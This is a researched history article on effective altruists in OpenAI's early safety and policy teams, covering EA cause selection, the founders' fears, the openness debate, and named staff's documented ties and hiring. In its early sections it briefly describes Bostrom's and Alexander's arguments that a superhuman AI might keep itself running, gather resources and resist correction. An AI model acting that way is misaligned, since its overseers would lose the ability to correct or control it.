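# Effective altruists in OpenAI's early safety and policy teams, 2016 to 2020

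## What were OpenAI and effective altruism in 2016?

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) developer best known for ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a small non-profit laboratory. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2010, whose members use evidence and estimates of expected value to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Between 2016 and 2020, several of the people who built OpenAI's safety and policy teams came from EA or institutions close to it. Many of them left in 2020 and 2021, some to found the rival company Anthropic. People still disagree about how much they influenced OpenAI, and the answer depends partly on what its founders believed before they arrived.

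### How effective altruists chose their causes

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao gives an early example of how effective altruists used it. In 2013 William MacAskill, a doctoral student who had co-founded the movement, compared a graduate who takes a job at a charity with one who gets rich and donates. He supposed that the rich graduate could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times more cost-effective than the one the graduate would otherwise have joined. He also supposed that half of the good done in the charity job would have happened anyway, which doubles the donor's advantage. Together, these assumptions imply that the donor does forty times as much good (2 × 10 × 2). Hao calls the inputs arbitrary.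 They are certainly guesses, and the result is no more reliable than the least reliable of them.

The movement's founders also developed a test for comparing whole problems. A problem deserves priority if it is large in scale, tractable (extra money or effort would make real progress on it) and neglected, so that the easy gains have not yet been made. By 2018 MacAskill was naming global health, factory farming and existential risk as three causes that scored well. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

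The third cause looks odd beside the first two until one does the sum. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain, or lower by 1 in 100,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive, roughly seven billion people in 2015. The expected value of the second option, in lives, is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 7{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 70{,}000$$

or seventy times the certain good. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born gets a far larger number. The weak point is the 1 in 100,000, which nobody can measure. In this example the two options break even at 1 in 7 million, so a donor who thinks the money buys less safety than that should save the thousand. Others distrust the method itself when the probabilities get this small. Open Philanthropy (2017), the movement's largest grantmaker, accepted the gamble openly: in explaining a grant to OpenAI, it wrote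 that it would invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

### How AI joined the list

Worry about AI is older than effective altruism. The *Timeline of AI safety*, a reference page on the field, includes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion" and dates the first organisation devoted to AI safety to 2000. According to the timeline, the field's connections with the young EA movement grew stronger in 2013. The next year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. A badly chosen goal could then lead to human extinction, even if the machine had no malice. The task of preventing this is now called alignment, which means making an AI system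 pursue what its designers or users intend.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico where people from Bostrom's circle met mainstream AI researchers. An open letter on AI followed, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on as research grants. That sum could have funded the field's two best-known institutes for about five years, since GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review of AI risk as a possible cause for donors, put their annual budgets at about $1 million each.

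On the three-part test, AI risk did very well on scale and neglectedness. Its tractability was doubtful, because nobody could be sure what useful work on machines that did not yet exist would look like. Open Philanthropy still made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed, was an Oxford University institute that researched existential risk. It opened in 2005 and closed in 2024.

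The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was originally called the Singularity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build a "friendly" self-improving AI. It later turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly ones.

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, advises people on how to do good with their careers. It later added a podcast and a job board.

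Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and took a board seat.

### OpenAI at its launch

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. It said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money (OpenAI, 2015). Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The other founding members were Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. Elon Musk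 co-chaired the organisation with Sam Altman, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

The announcement put the donors' commitments at $1 billion. The founders' emails show how they arrived at that number. Many of these emails became public through a lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI in 2024 and lost before a jury in May 2026, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The two sides in the lawsuit chose most of what was released, so the absence of something from the emails proves little. According to the *OpenAI email archives*, compiled on the forum LessWrong, Musk wrote in November 2015 that $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't give. OpenAI (2024) later said that the non-profit had raised less than $45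 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about a seventh of the announced figure in total. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* gives Musk's total as $38 million. A later donor's gift of $30 million was therefore large compared with the money OpenAI actually received.

OpenAI also promised to be open, as its name implied. It said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the Future of Life Institute's site on the day of the launch, and in that copy the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the page now on OpenAI's site and from a quotation published six days after the launch.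 Two versions were evidently in circulation within a week, so it would be rash to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise based on either wording.

### What Musk and Altman already feared

The two chairmen are the best evidence that not everyone at OpenAI who talked about human extinction got the idea from effective altruists.

Musk's worry about AI has a known source outside effective altruism. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, met him at a conference in 2012 and later visited his rocket factory. In *The control key* (2023), Hassabis recalls that Musk described his Mars rockets as insurance against world war, asteroids or the collapse of civilisation, and that he told Musk to add AI to the list. By 2014 Musk was one of the public figures drawing attention to the subject. His remark that AIs are "potentially more dangerous than nukes" was already famous when Scott Alexander,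 whose blog Slate Star Codex had many effective altruist readers, quoted it in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

Musk also feared that one company would control the technology. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he wrote that it was wise to treat AI with caution and keep its power out of the hands of any one company or person, and that he and his partners had created OpenAI for this reason.

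Months before OpenAI's launch, Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He expected such a machine to be indifferent to people rather than evil, and thought it might wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, because most goals could make use of the resources people need. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he wrote, he had learned that programs often reach their objective in ways nobody predicted. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic, but did not mention effective altruism in the post. In June 2015 he told a conference audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, recorded this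 remark and Altman's wish for the American government to spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety.

Altman's emails to Musk show the same mixture of dread and ambition. On 25 May 2015 he wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, someone other than Google should do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", governed by five people: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself. So Altman had Moskovitz, one of the movement's main funders, in mind from the start, although the launch announcement listed no role for Moskovitz.

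Both men shared effective altruists' fears about AI, and Altman also had a book in common with them, but neither fact makes someone an effective altruist. Evidence that EA influenced OpenAI has to be more specific than concern about AI risk.

### The quarrel over openness

The founders and the people around EA disagreed on the important question of whether many AIs would be safer than a few. In a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman and Musk argued that they would be. Levy asked whether open technology might empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs in their hands would contain the occasional bad actor, whereas a single vastly powerful AI that went wrong would meet no resistance.

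Alexander's essay appeared on 17 December, six days after the launch. He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong kind of developer. Their argument assumed that whoever has a superhuman AI can control it. Alexander instead imagined that control is hard and that two teams, led by Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, are racing to build one. Dr. Good will test a system for as long as safety requires, while Dr. Amoral does not worry about safety and therefore works faster. Dr. Good can win only by having better researchers and better ideas. If Dr. Good publishes those ideas, Dr. Amoral will download them, skip the testing and switch the machine on.

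How bad this is also depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow, many roughly equal systems can check one another, as Altman hoped. In a "hard takeoff", AI goes from feeble to superhuman within weeks or months, which leaves no time for that balance to form. Control is difficult because computers do what people tell them, which is often different from what people meant, and a system cleverer than its makers might resist correction. Alexander granted that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would keep anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. But he argued that if there was a hard takeoff and control was difficult, openness might lead to everyone's death. He thought monopoly was a much smaller danger, and one that governments and competitors had contained before.

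Alexander's case for taking a hard takeoff seriously rests largely on an analogy to evolution. It took tens of millions of years to get from cows to early humans, then only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The analogy is a loose guide to how fast engineers can improve software. The rest of his argument holds even if the analogy is quite doubtful, because a modest chance of a hard takeoff is enough to make giving everything away look reckless. He was less sure of the founders' motives. After talking to people in the field, he suspected that competition was growing so fast that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who knew the risks.

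The essay soon reached the founders through Hassabis, by then their chief competitor, who sent it to Musk on 2 January 2016 with a warning that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem". Earlier releases of the email had blacked out Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) supplies it. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and within the hour Sutskever conceded that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, if only for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

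Three weeks after the launch, before the safety and policy teams existed, two founders had agreed privately that OpenAI would one day have to stop publishing. In March 2016, Brockman proposed a milder version for public use, suggesting that they tell a magazine's fact checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Staff with EA ties may have influenced when and how OpenAI later held back a model, but they did not have to introduce the idea.

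The other side had no settled doctrine either. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged more openness mostly beneficial in the short term. He found the longer-term effects complex, and thought that whether openness was good might depend on whether one cares mainly about people alive now or equally about all future generations. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people working on AI safety disagreed among themselves. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly, and listed Alexander's essay among its sources. It added that OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

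### Timeline, 2015 to 2021

Most of these dates come from the *Timeline of AI safety*, but the dates of Musk's exit and the change in corporate structure come from OpenAI's own chronology of its dispute with him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds its AI conference in Puerto Rico |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI launches as a non-profit |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area; OpenAI's safety work picks up pace |
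| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its $30 million grant to OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI |
| February 2019 | OpenAI unveils GPT-2, a text-generating model, and at first withholds the full version |
| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a company that can take investment, with a cap on investors' profits |
| 2020 | OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a much larger successor |
| Late 2020 to 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues leave and start Anthropic; Paul Christiano leaves and starts the Alignment Research Center |

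## Which early safety and policy staff had ties to effective altruism?

An employee's fear that AI could end humanity is weak evidence of ties to effective altruism, because Altman and Musk shared that fear and neither learned it by joining the movement. This section relies instead on what people have publicly said about themselves and what organisations have published about who worked for them, advised them or received their money. It excludes gossip and connections through friends, housemates or spouses. This rule misses some real connections, but it avoids assuming that people share the views of those close to them.

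A person has a self-described tie if they have publicly said that they are an effective altruist or belong to one of the movement's organisations, usually Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to charities they consider especially effective. A person has an institutional tie if they worked for, advised or received money from an EA or existential-risk organisation. Someone can have one kind of tie without the other. A programmer can give away a tenth of her salary for decades without working for or receiving money from any of these organisations, and an academic can join an existential-risk institute mainly because it will fund research he already wanted to do.

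The timing of these ties also matters, because a pledge made in 2010 may have affected someone's work at OpenAI in 2018, but a grant they received after leaving cannot have.

### Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano

Amodei came to AI from biology. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he recalls thinking that AI might eventually solve biology's problems. He worked with the researcher Andrew Ng at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, spent a year at Google, and joined OpenAI a few months after it started. He says he "basically led all of research there for several years". That may overstate his role, since Sutskever had been research director from the launch, but Amodei was among the most senior researchers.

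Daniela Amodei has said that her brother Dario was a fan of GiveWell in about 2007 or 2008, when the charity evaluator was new. He also wrote a guest post for its blog. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he and Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. Kaplan told an audience about the journey in 2025.

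Unlike a friend's anecdote or a sister's memory, Amodei's signature on the Giving What We Can pledge is enough to place him in the movement. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) names him among the pledge's public signatories. He was the 43rd person to sign. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* numbers its early members, and numbers 14 to 18 all joined in November 2009, so Amodei very probably signed years before OpenAI existed.

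Amodei also advised Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Open Philanthropy called him one of its scientific advisors in its account of helping to fund the Future of Life Institute's research grants, the programme that Musk had started with $10 million. He sat on the panel that reviewed the applications. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers by then, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky. Amodei was working for OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

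Christiano's documented tie to effective altruism is through Open Philanthropy, which interviewed him in the spring of 2015 as part of its investigation of AI risk. He was then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and OpenAI's launch was still months away. According to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he thought that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for advanced systems, but that those systems might also help with other existential risks. He was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

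Christiano was more confident about what a funder should do. He thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risks from AI by entering the field, even if some of its money went to work that sped AI up, because it might push the whole field towards safety. He also favoured general improvements, such as bringing in more talented researchers, because they would make many kinds of project more likely to succeed, including projects to reduce the unintended consequences of AI. Someone who reasons this way can take a job at an AI company with a clear conscience, but it is an inference that this reasoning motivated Christiano. He could not have had OpenAI in mind, because it did not yet exist.

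Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation also credits him with "foundational work" on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. It published this description in 2026 when it appointed him to its board, and organisations tend to describe new directors favourably. The starting date, at least, is consistent with the March 2017 disclosure.

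Amodei and Christiano could both connect OpenAI directly to Open Philanthropy, and showing this doesn't require guessing at their private beliefs. The evidence about those beliefs is less even. Amodei's pledge commits him to giving, and Christiano weighs AI policy in his interview by its effect on existential risk, but neither document contains the sentence "I am an effective altruist".

### Amanda Askell, Ben Mann and Jack Clark

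Askell's ties to effective altruism are the easiest to establish. In the *About Me* biography on her website, she says that she has been involved in effective altruism since around 2010 and belongs to Giving What We Can. She was the 67th person to sign its pledge, which fits that date. She has also appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

She trained as a philosopher at Oxford and New York University, where she wrote her doctoral thesis on infinite ethics, the problem of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good or bad. At OpenAI she was a research scientist on the policy team, but much of her work was about safety. She studied debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and human baselines, which measure how well people do a task for comparison with a machine.

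Askell's own statement is sufficient evidence of her ties to effective altruism. Journalists often mention her former marriage to MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, but the marriage alone would be weak evidence.

Ben Mann, an engineer who worked on GPT-3 and left to help found Anthropic, published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", as Transformer notes. The title suggests he had adopted the label recently, nearly a decade after Askell did.

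Jack Clark, who managed the policy team, came from technology journalism rather than from philosophy or an Oxford institute. Transformer lists him with Amodei and Askell among the people who have signed the pledge, but does not say when he signed. If he did so before joining OpenAI, he already had a tie to the movement when he built the team, but a pledge signed at Anthropic would have no bearing on how he ran policy at OpenAI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but a public pledge is easy to check and there is little reason to doubt this one.

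The pledge is also a promise about money, not AI, and it isn't legally enforceable. The economist Michael Kremer, who later shared a Nobel prize for experiments on reducing poverty, joined in November 2009. Clark's signature shows that he takes giving seriously and doesn't mind public association with an EA organisation, but not what he thought about human extinction or whether the pledge changed any decision he made about an OpenAI model.

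### Miles Brundage and Michael Page

Brundage had an institutional tie to effective altruism just before he joined OpenAI. According to his website, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2016 to 2018, then worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. He began as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and finished as senior advisor for "AGI readiness", meaning preparation for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). CNAS, an American think tank whose AI Governance Forum he belongs to, also lists the Oxford fellowship in its biography, *Dr. Miles Brundage*.

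Before Oxford, he had followed a fairly ordinary path through American science policy. He spent two years at the Department of Energy's advanced research agency, then studied the social side of science and technology at Arizona State University, where he completed his doctorate in 2019. Two mainstream American institutions, the National Science Foundation and the Bipartisan Policy Center, supported his academic research, as did the Future of Life Institute, which exists largely because of worries about catastrophic risk. Someone with this background could have entered AI policy with or without effective altruism.

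Neither biography describes him as an effective altruist. This is weak evidence that he wasn't one, because professional biographies usually list jobs and leave out moral commitments, though Askell's includes hers.

Whether the Future of Humanity Institute counts as an EA organisation is partly a matter of judgement. It is older than the movement, and a researcher could work there on existential risk without holding any view on other EA causes, such as malaria prevention. But by 2017 it was an Open Philanthropy grantee. In explaining its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy said it was well placed to improve connections between OpenAI and groups such as the institute. Brundage moved from the institute to OpenAI in 2018. The timing suggests a possible connection, but neither biography links his move to the grant.

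Michael Page is harder to classify because his documented tie to effective altruism came later. He was a lawyer who had clerked for a federal appeals judge, worked at the Washington law firm Williams & Connolly, and litigated for the consumer group Public Citizen before becoming OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor. CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, says he was a research fellow there after OpenAI. When the fellowship ended, Open Philanthropy recommended a $52,500 grant to support him on short projects while he considered his next career step, and praised his expertise in forecasting and AI policy.

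He received that money after leaving OpenAI. It shows that Open Philanthropy thought well of him by then, but not whether he had any connection to effective altruism when he was advising OpenAI on ethics.

He now seems to use the name Page Hedley. The Org's *Page Hedley* describes someone who, like him, was OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor, held a research fellowship at CSET, where he founded its Foretell forecasting project, and took a law degree at Cornell. Two different people are very unlikely to share all of that, but the identification is an inference from matching careers. If it is right, he later led the Forecasting Research Institute and was AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on AI safety among other causes. That would mean his institutional ties to the movement's funders grew stronger after OpenAI. The evidence rule excludes the natural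 guess that these ties began earlier.

### Stepping back from the label

Some of the people with the most visible connections to effective altruism no longer want the label, and Daniela Amodei is the best-known example. She left OpenAI with her brother to found Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that she is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. When Wired asked her about effective altruism that year, she said that she was not the expert on it, did not "identify with that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

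Many effective altruists found this hard to accept. The website for her 2017 wedding, which she appears to have written, said that she and Karnofsky were "both excited about effective altruism". This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that she knew little about the subject, though she may have been excited about the idea without joining the movement, or may have changed her mind over the next eight years.

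In 2026 Daniela Amodei compared herself to people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways "but don't have a political affiliation". This fits what is publicly known about her. She and her brother Dario gave money to GiveWell in their twenties, and neither has publicly embraced the EA label. She is probably best described as sympathetic to EA but not a member, both now and during her time at OpenAI. Her brother's case is slightly different because he signed a pledge that makes him a member of an EA organisation.

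Askell told Wired for the same article that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Her remark was about the company and does not contradict her biography. One check on her claim is Transformer's report that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Anthropic clearly has more active effective altruists than its rivals. Thirty people are still a small part of a workforce that KSL puts at 5,300, although many sympathisers would not attend a conference.

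The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may explain why people distanced themselves from effective altruism (EA), though this is hard to prove. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors and credited it with his choice of career. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that EA then fell out of fashion in the technology industry as quickly as it had caught on, and that many people dropped the affiliation, but its social networks, values and vocabulary survived. Bankman-Fried had also been an early investor in Anthropic, so the company's founders had a particular reason to distance themselves.

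This makes statements from 2025 and 2026 poor guides to what people believed in 2018. Statements from before the collapse are not necessarily more sincere. Hao describes a movement that by 2021 and 2022 offered money, jobs and an insular social life to people who worked on AI safety, so calling oneself an effective altruist could be useful. The best evidence of conviction comes from commitments that required a sacrifice at the time, such as a promise to give away a tenth of one's income.

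### A small count

The table groups eight people whose ties to effective altruism, some of them disputed, are on the public record. "Sympathy only" means someone has spoken warmly of the movement without claiming to belong to it.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Documented tie | Kind and timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Senior research leader; joined a few months after the launch | Signed the Giving What We Can pledge; advised Open Philanthropy | Self-described and institutional; both probably older than his OpenAI job | Transformer; Open Philanthropy |
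| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research, 2017 to 2021 | Advised Open Philanthropy | Institutional; by March 2017 | Open Philanthropy; OpenAI Foundation |
| Amanda Askell | Research scientist on the policy team | In the movement since around 2010; Giving What We Can member | Self-described; older than OpenAI | *About Me* |
| Ben Mann | Engineer | Wrote in 2019 that he identified as an effective altruist | Self-described; 2019 | Transformer |
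| Jack Clark | Managed the policy team | Signed the Giving What We Can pledge | Self-described; date unknown | Transformer |
| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher, later head of policy research; 2018 to 2024 | Research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2016 to 2018 | Institutional; just before OpenAI | Brundage; CNAS |
| Michael Page | Policy and ethics advisor | Received an Open Philanthropy grant | Institutional; after OpenAI | CSET; Open Philanthropy |
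| Daniela Amodei | Left with the other founders of Anthropic | Has expressed enthusiasm; declines the label | Sympathy only | Transformer |

Four of the eight have a self-described tie, and one of them, Dario Amodei, also has an institutional tie. Christiano, Brundage and Page have only institutional ties. Five people had a tie before they left OpenAI: Dario Amodei, Christiano, Askell, Mann and Brundage. It is unclear whether Clark made his pledge before he left.

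Nobody in the table is classed as "none found", because the sample consists of eight people whose connections had already attracted attention. A fair count would apply the same checks to every OpenAI author of the main safety papers and everyone on the policy team in about 2019. It would include at least Geoffrey Irving, Chris Olah, Beth Barnes, Nisan Stiennon, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Danny Hernandez, Daniel Ziegler, Cullen O'Keefe and the co-founder John Schulman. Their absence from the table is not evidence for or against a tie to effective altruism.

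The eight are too few to show whether a minority or nearly all of the group had ties to effective altruism once those eleven people are added. If none of the eleven had a tie, 5 of the 19 would have had one from their OpenAI years or earlier. If all eleven did, and the ties of Clark and Page also proved to be old enough, the figure would be 18 of 19.

Even a complete count would probably be too low. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organization generally stopped publishing personal relationships between its staff and its grantees in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly because some seemed to intrude on people's privacy. The disclosure about Amodei and Christiano is one of the few still there. A researcher who finds no relationship on the site today therefore can't conclude that there was none.

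More is also known about the staff who became famous. Fortune (2026) put the wealth of Clark and both Amodeis at $3.7 billion each, and journalists look into the pasts of billionaires. Few people have read the old blog posts of a researcher who spent two years on OpenAI's safety team and then took a less prominent job. Staff who went to Anthropic did have closer ties to EA than their former colleagues, but the extra scrutiny is bound to make the difference look larger.

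A headcount also gives a junior engineer who identifies as an effective altruist the same weight as the person in charge of research, although only the person in charge can decide what the laboratory works on.

### Were many of the safety staff "early adherents"?

Hao makes the strongest published claim about the group in *Gods and Demons*, where she writes that many people in OpenAI's "Safety clan", the staff most concerned about catastrophic risk, were early adherents of effective altruism. She gives no names or numbers in the passage, so the claim has to be checked person by person.

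Askell and Dario Amodei can be described as early effective altruists. Askell dates her involvement to around 2010, and Amodei's pledge number puts him among the first few dozen members of Giving What We Can. Mann came to the movement later, writing in 2019 that he "now" identified with it. Clark's involvement is undated, so it is unclear whether he was early.

The public evidence is too weak to call Brundage an adherent of effective altruism, since his fellowship was a job. Christiano may well have been an adherent. He was talking to Open Philanthropy about existential risk in 2015 and advising it by 2017, but the documents that record this establish only a working relationship.

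Documents can't yet support Hao's word "many." Two people clearly fit the whole description, and a handful more fit some of it. Hao has reported on OpenAI for years and may know of others she doesn't name, so her claim could easily be true, but readers can't verify it.

The group's importance is clearer from its members' seniority than from their number. Amodei was one of the leaders of OpenAI's research, Christiano ran its alignment work, and Brundage rose to run its policy research. All three had documented ties to EA or existential-risk organisations.

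## How were they recruited?

Daniel Ziegler, a young programmer on leave from a Stanford doctorate, wanted to join OpenAI's safety team. Dario Amodei, who led the team, told him what to read, and Ziegler started work there in May 2018.

People joined the safety and policy teams through contacts at OpenAI, through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on the advice of 80,000 Hours, or by answering an advertisement. These routes overlapped. Ziegler came to the field through effective altruism, had contacts at OpenAI, and went through an ordinary interview, so crediting his hiring to any one of these would be partly arbitrary. He later went on the 80,000 Hours podcast to encourage others to follow the same path.

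### How Daniel Ziegler got in

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) contains Ziegler's own account. He studied computer science at MIT, and towards the end of his degree he looked for a career that would make a difference to the world. He says he came to AI safety "through effective altruism", having become convinced that AI could plausibly have a huge effect fairly soon. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, and he had helped to prove that a file system would never lose data. Machine learning was new to him, but Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in it.

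He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot to catch up on and, perhaps more importantly, no research plan of his own that he thought would matter much. A genetic test that wrongly suggested a heart condition added to the strain. He spent a couple of months thinking, helped a little with a project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and decided he would rather build things as an engineer. He then applied to OpenAI and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

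Ziegler spent about six weeks preparing for the OpenAI interview. Amodei had sent him a list of roughly fifty papers, compiled by safety team researcher Josh Achiam, on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to raise a score. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two of the papers a day and rebuilt a handful as working programs, in some weeks spending 12 hours a day on this. They lost one week to a quirk in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Their version of one algorithm performed far worse than OpenAI's, mostly because of small differences in how the two programs prepared images from Atari games, and fixing those differences helped more than fixing their real mistakes.

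This practice was tedious but very close to the job. OpenAI asked candidates for research engineering posts to write machine-learning code in the interview, and Ziegler thought he got the post mostly by doing well there. He admitted that his grasp of the basics was still shaky, but he had practice at the right things because Amodei had told him what they were. When Wiblin suggested that knowing people at OpenAI must have helped him decide what to study, Ziegler agreed that it was "definitely essential". Without that advice, an equally able candidate might have spent the same six weeks on a statistics textbook. 80,000 Hours linked to Achiam's list when it published the interview, so later applicants could use the list without knowing Amodei.

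MIRI offered Ziegler a job too. He found its search for a formal theory of agents appealing, but he preferred ideas he could already test by experiment, using techniques people were likely to apply in the next couple of decades. After comparing the groups working on AI safety, he judged OpenAI's approach the most promising, and he was happy to borrow its safety team's research agenda while he developed his own. Effective altruism's influence is clearer in his decision to apply to OpenAI than in OpenAI's decision to hire him.

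On the episode's page, 80,000 Hours contrasts Ziegler's six weeks of preparation with a doctorate that might have taken six years. The comparison makes his route look shorter than it was, because it leaves out his computer science degree from MIT, some strong undergraduate research and a couple of months of reflection. Ziegler expected most people to take somewhat longer, and said he was privileged to be able to spend the time trying.

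### Knowing someone

Personal contacts also helped people whose route had little to do with effective altruism. In the spring of 2016 Catherine Olsson, Ziegler's fellow guest on the podcast, was unhappy in a neuroscience doctorate at New York University. She wrote to Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether OpenAI had any jobs, and it was hiring software engineers. She built software as a trial in the afternoons and evenings, then moved to San Francisco and joined. She worked on game-playing AI, not on the safety team. Some of her friends worried about AI's long-term effects, which made her curious, but she also gave career prestige and high pay as reasons for the move.

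Danny Hernandez was recruited through a mixture of personal contact and the movement's institutions. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) describes his move from video games to AI research. He was a data scientist at Twitch, a video game streaming site. After reading two books on measurement and forecasting and attending a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, he started asking colleagues to put probabilities on their plans. He built a quiz in a day to train them in calibration, so that things they called 80% likely would happen about 80% of the time. About a hundred of Twitch's roughly one thousand employees took it within a day, and 97% said they would recommend it to a colleague.

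Open Philanthropy wanted training of this kind for its own staff. Hernandez consulted for the organisation and helped some of its programme officers make their first forecasts. By his account, Open Philanthropy became particularly interested in forecasting AI and thought this would be especially valuable work for someone like him. He began the work there and moved to OpenAI to continue it because, he explained, forecasters need experts' time and an AI laboratory is the best place to get it.

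He said in the careers part of the 80,000 Hours interview that "there was never a job description of my job at OpenAI". He met someone who worked there, they talked more and more often, and that person became his manager. He recommended that listeners do the same by asking a researcher what to learn over the next three months, coming back with something interesting, and continuing until the conversations were weekly and amounted to a job. Before joining OpenAI, his friend Tom Brown, an engineer, had asked Brockman what to learn.

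Hernandez did not name the person who became his manager. Amodei is an obvious candidate because he advised Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI and wrote *AI and Compute* with Hernandez, but this is a guess. Open Philanthropy's influence on Hernandez's choice of subject is better documented, as Hernandez described it himself.

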